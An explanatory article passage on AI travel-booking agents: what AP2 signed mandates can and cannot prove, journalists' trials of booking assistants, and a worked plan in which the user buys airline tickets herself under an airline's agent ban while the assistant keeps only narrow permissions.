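A signed record is most useful when something has gone wrong and the parties disagree about who agreed to what.

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Intent | The payment matched the booking and amount the customer approved | That the customer understood the fare's conditions |
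| Closed checkout mandate | Someone with the right key approved these items from this seller | That the flight suited the traveller |
| Closed payment mandate | The same approval covered payment for that checkout | That the price was a good one |
| Open mandate | The user accepted a set of conditions | That the conditions captured everything the user wanted |
| Receipts | The seller and the processor accepted or rejected the mandates | That the rest of the trip still works |

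Suppose the assistant misread Ana's dates and proposed flights on 15 May. If she confirmed without noticing, every signature would be valid, and the records would be evidence that she had approved the wrong day. When Hossain and colleagues tested approval prompts, they found that people do overlook such mistakes.

AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, which is the most uncertain part of the job, so the mandates apply only after that step. It also doesn't specify who pays when a purchase goes wrong, or how one shopping agent can hand a mandate to another. A lead agent that gave S5 to a separate payment agent would need some other way to pass on Ana's approval.

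The strength of the proof also depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 allows signing with either the user's own credential or a trusted agent provider's. If the provider's is used, the record shows that the provider vouched for Ana's approval, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is between Ana and the provider.

### How far assistants get with real bookings

Journalists' attempts to book trips with assistants suggest that companies' rules are only part of the difficulty. These were single attempts, so they don't show how common the problems are.

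A writer for Afar asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún on fixed dates. The agent clicked through dozens of Google Flights screens and took 21 minutes to find a $767 ticket. It stopped to ask for the traveller's details and again to ask whether to go ahead. Google's AI Mode, a search tool that can't make the booking, found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. Meta's agent, Muse, found the same lower fare in three minutes and offered to book the flight through a payment service that hides the card number from the AI.

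The tool with the least power to act found the cheaper fare fastest. One search can't establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the argument for keeping S2 separate from S5. An assistant can compare fares without controlling a browser or using a payment card.

In The Business Times' *Last to board*, a journalist asked Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel company ixigo, for a trip to a conference in Mumbai for under 50,000 rupees ($523). He wanted to attend the first two days and stay near the venue. Tara suggested flights a week before the event. The journalist had to choose the flight, enter his details and pay for it himself. Tara showed hotels only after he had booked, so he had to buy the flight before he could see whether the whole trip fitted his budget.

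The dates were wrong because Tara had too few permissions. Ixigo's co-founder, Rajnish Kumar, said Tara should have looked up the conference but could use only certain sources, such as Google's database of places. The company limits Tara's tools because it finds that an assistant with more of them behaves less predictably. That concern is reasonable, but looking up a public event carries little risk, and Tara couldn't do the first part of the job without it.

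Few people seem ready to let an AI agent make purchases for them. In a survey by the travel research company Skift, cited by Afar, 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in one week around Halloween.

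### Ana buys the tickets herself

Suppose the fare for Ana's flights is still €620, but her airline has adopted a rule like United's. The assistant can't complete S5, even if Ana permits it. It should find this out while choosing the flights in S4, not at the payment page. It also shouldn't pick a worse flight from another airline just because it could book that one itself. Ana would probably rather spend a few minutes filling in a form and get the better flight.

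The assistant prepares the purchase and Ana completes it:

1. The assistant repeats the search through a service that allows agents, to make sure the fare is still €620.
2. It sends Ana a link to the flights, with the flight numbers, dates, expected price and any extras she can decline. In the same message, it asks whether it may book the hotel for €760 once she has the tickets.
3. Ana signs in to the airline's website, checks the details and pays.
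4. She gives the assistant the confirmation, and it checks the dates, the price and both passengers' names.
5. The assistant books the hotel.

The assistant can't fill in United's form for Ana to review, because United's rule also covers agents that a person supervises. Ana told the assistant to check with her, but she approves the flights by paying for them herself, so it doesn't need to ask her separately.

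In the original plan, S5 and S6 both needed Ana's approval but neither depended on the other, so the assistant could have run them in parallel. Now S6 has to wait for the airline's confirmation, because the assistant can't control when or whether Ana buys the tickets. She might be interrupted, or find that the last seats have gone. If she chose to fly home on 17 May instead, she would need three hotel nights, and the assistant would have to ask her again. If rooms were scarce, she could approve one with free cancellation before buying the tickets.

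The table shows the revised plan.

| Subtask | Who performs it | Company that has to accept the agent | Permissions the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1. Check the calendar | Assistant | Calendar service | View availability |
| S2. Search flights | Assistant | Flight search service | Search |
| S3. Search hotels | Assistant | Hotel search service | Search |
| S4. Choose an itinerary | Assistant | None | None |
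| S5. Buy the flights | Ana | None, because no agent is involved | None |
| S6. Book the hotel | Assistant, after S5 | Hotel booking service and card provider | Make one booking, charge €760 |
| S7. Update the calendar and email Ben | Assistant | Calendar and email services | Add events, send one email |

The assistant no longer needs permission to buy tickets or charge €620 to the card. It still needs the card for the hotel, so the trip uses seven different permissions instead of eight. No subtask uses the airline account any more, so Ana should remove the assistant's access to it. If she had shared her password, she should change it. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026) reports that United gives its customers the same advice.

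Giving a step to a person can also create a new reason to ask for access. The assistant has to learn that Ana has bought the tickets. It could watch her inbox for the airline's email, but it would need permission to read her mailbox. If Ana pastes the confirmation into the conversation, which takes a few seconds, the assistant doesn't need that permission.

Check-in comes later, and the assistant can add a reminder to the flight's calendar entry, which S7 already allows it to create. If the airline asks about banned items, Ana and Ben will have to answer the questions about their own bags themselves.
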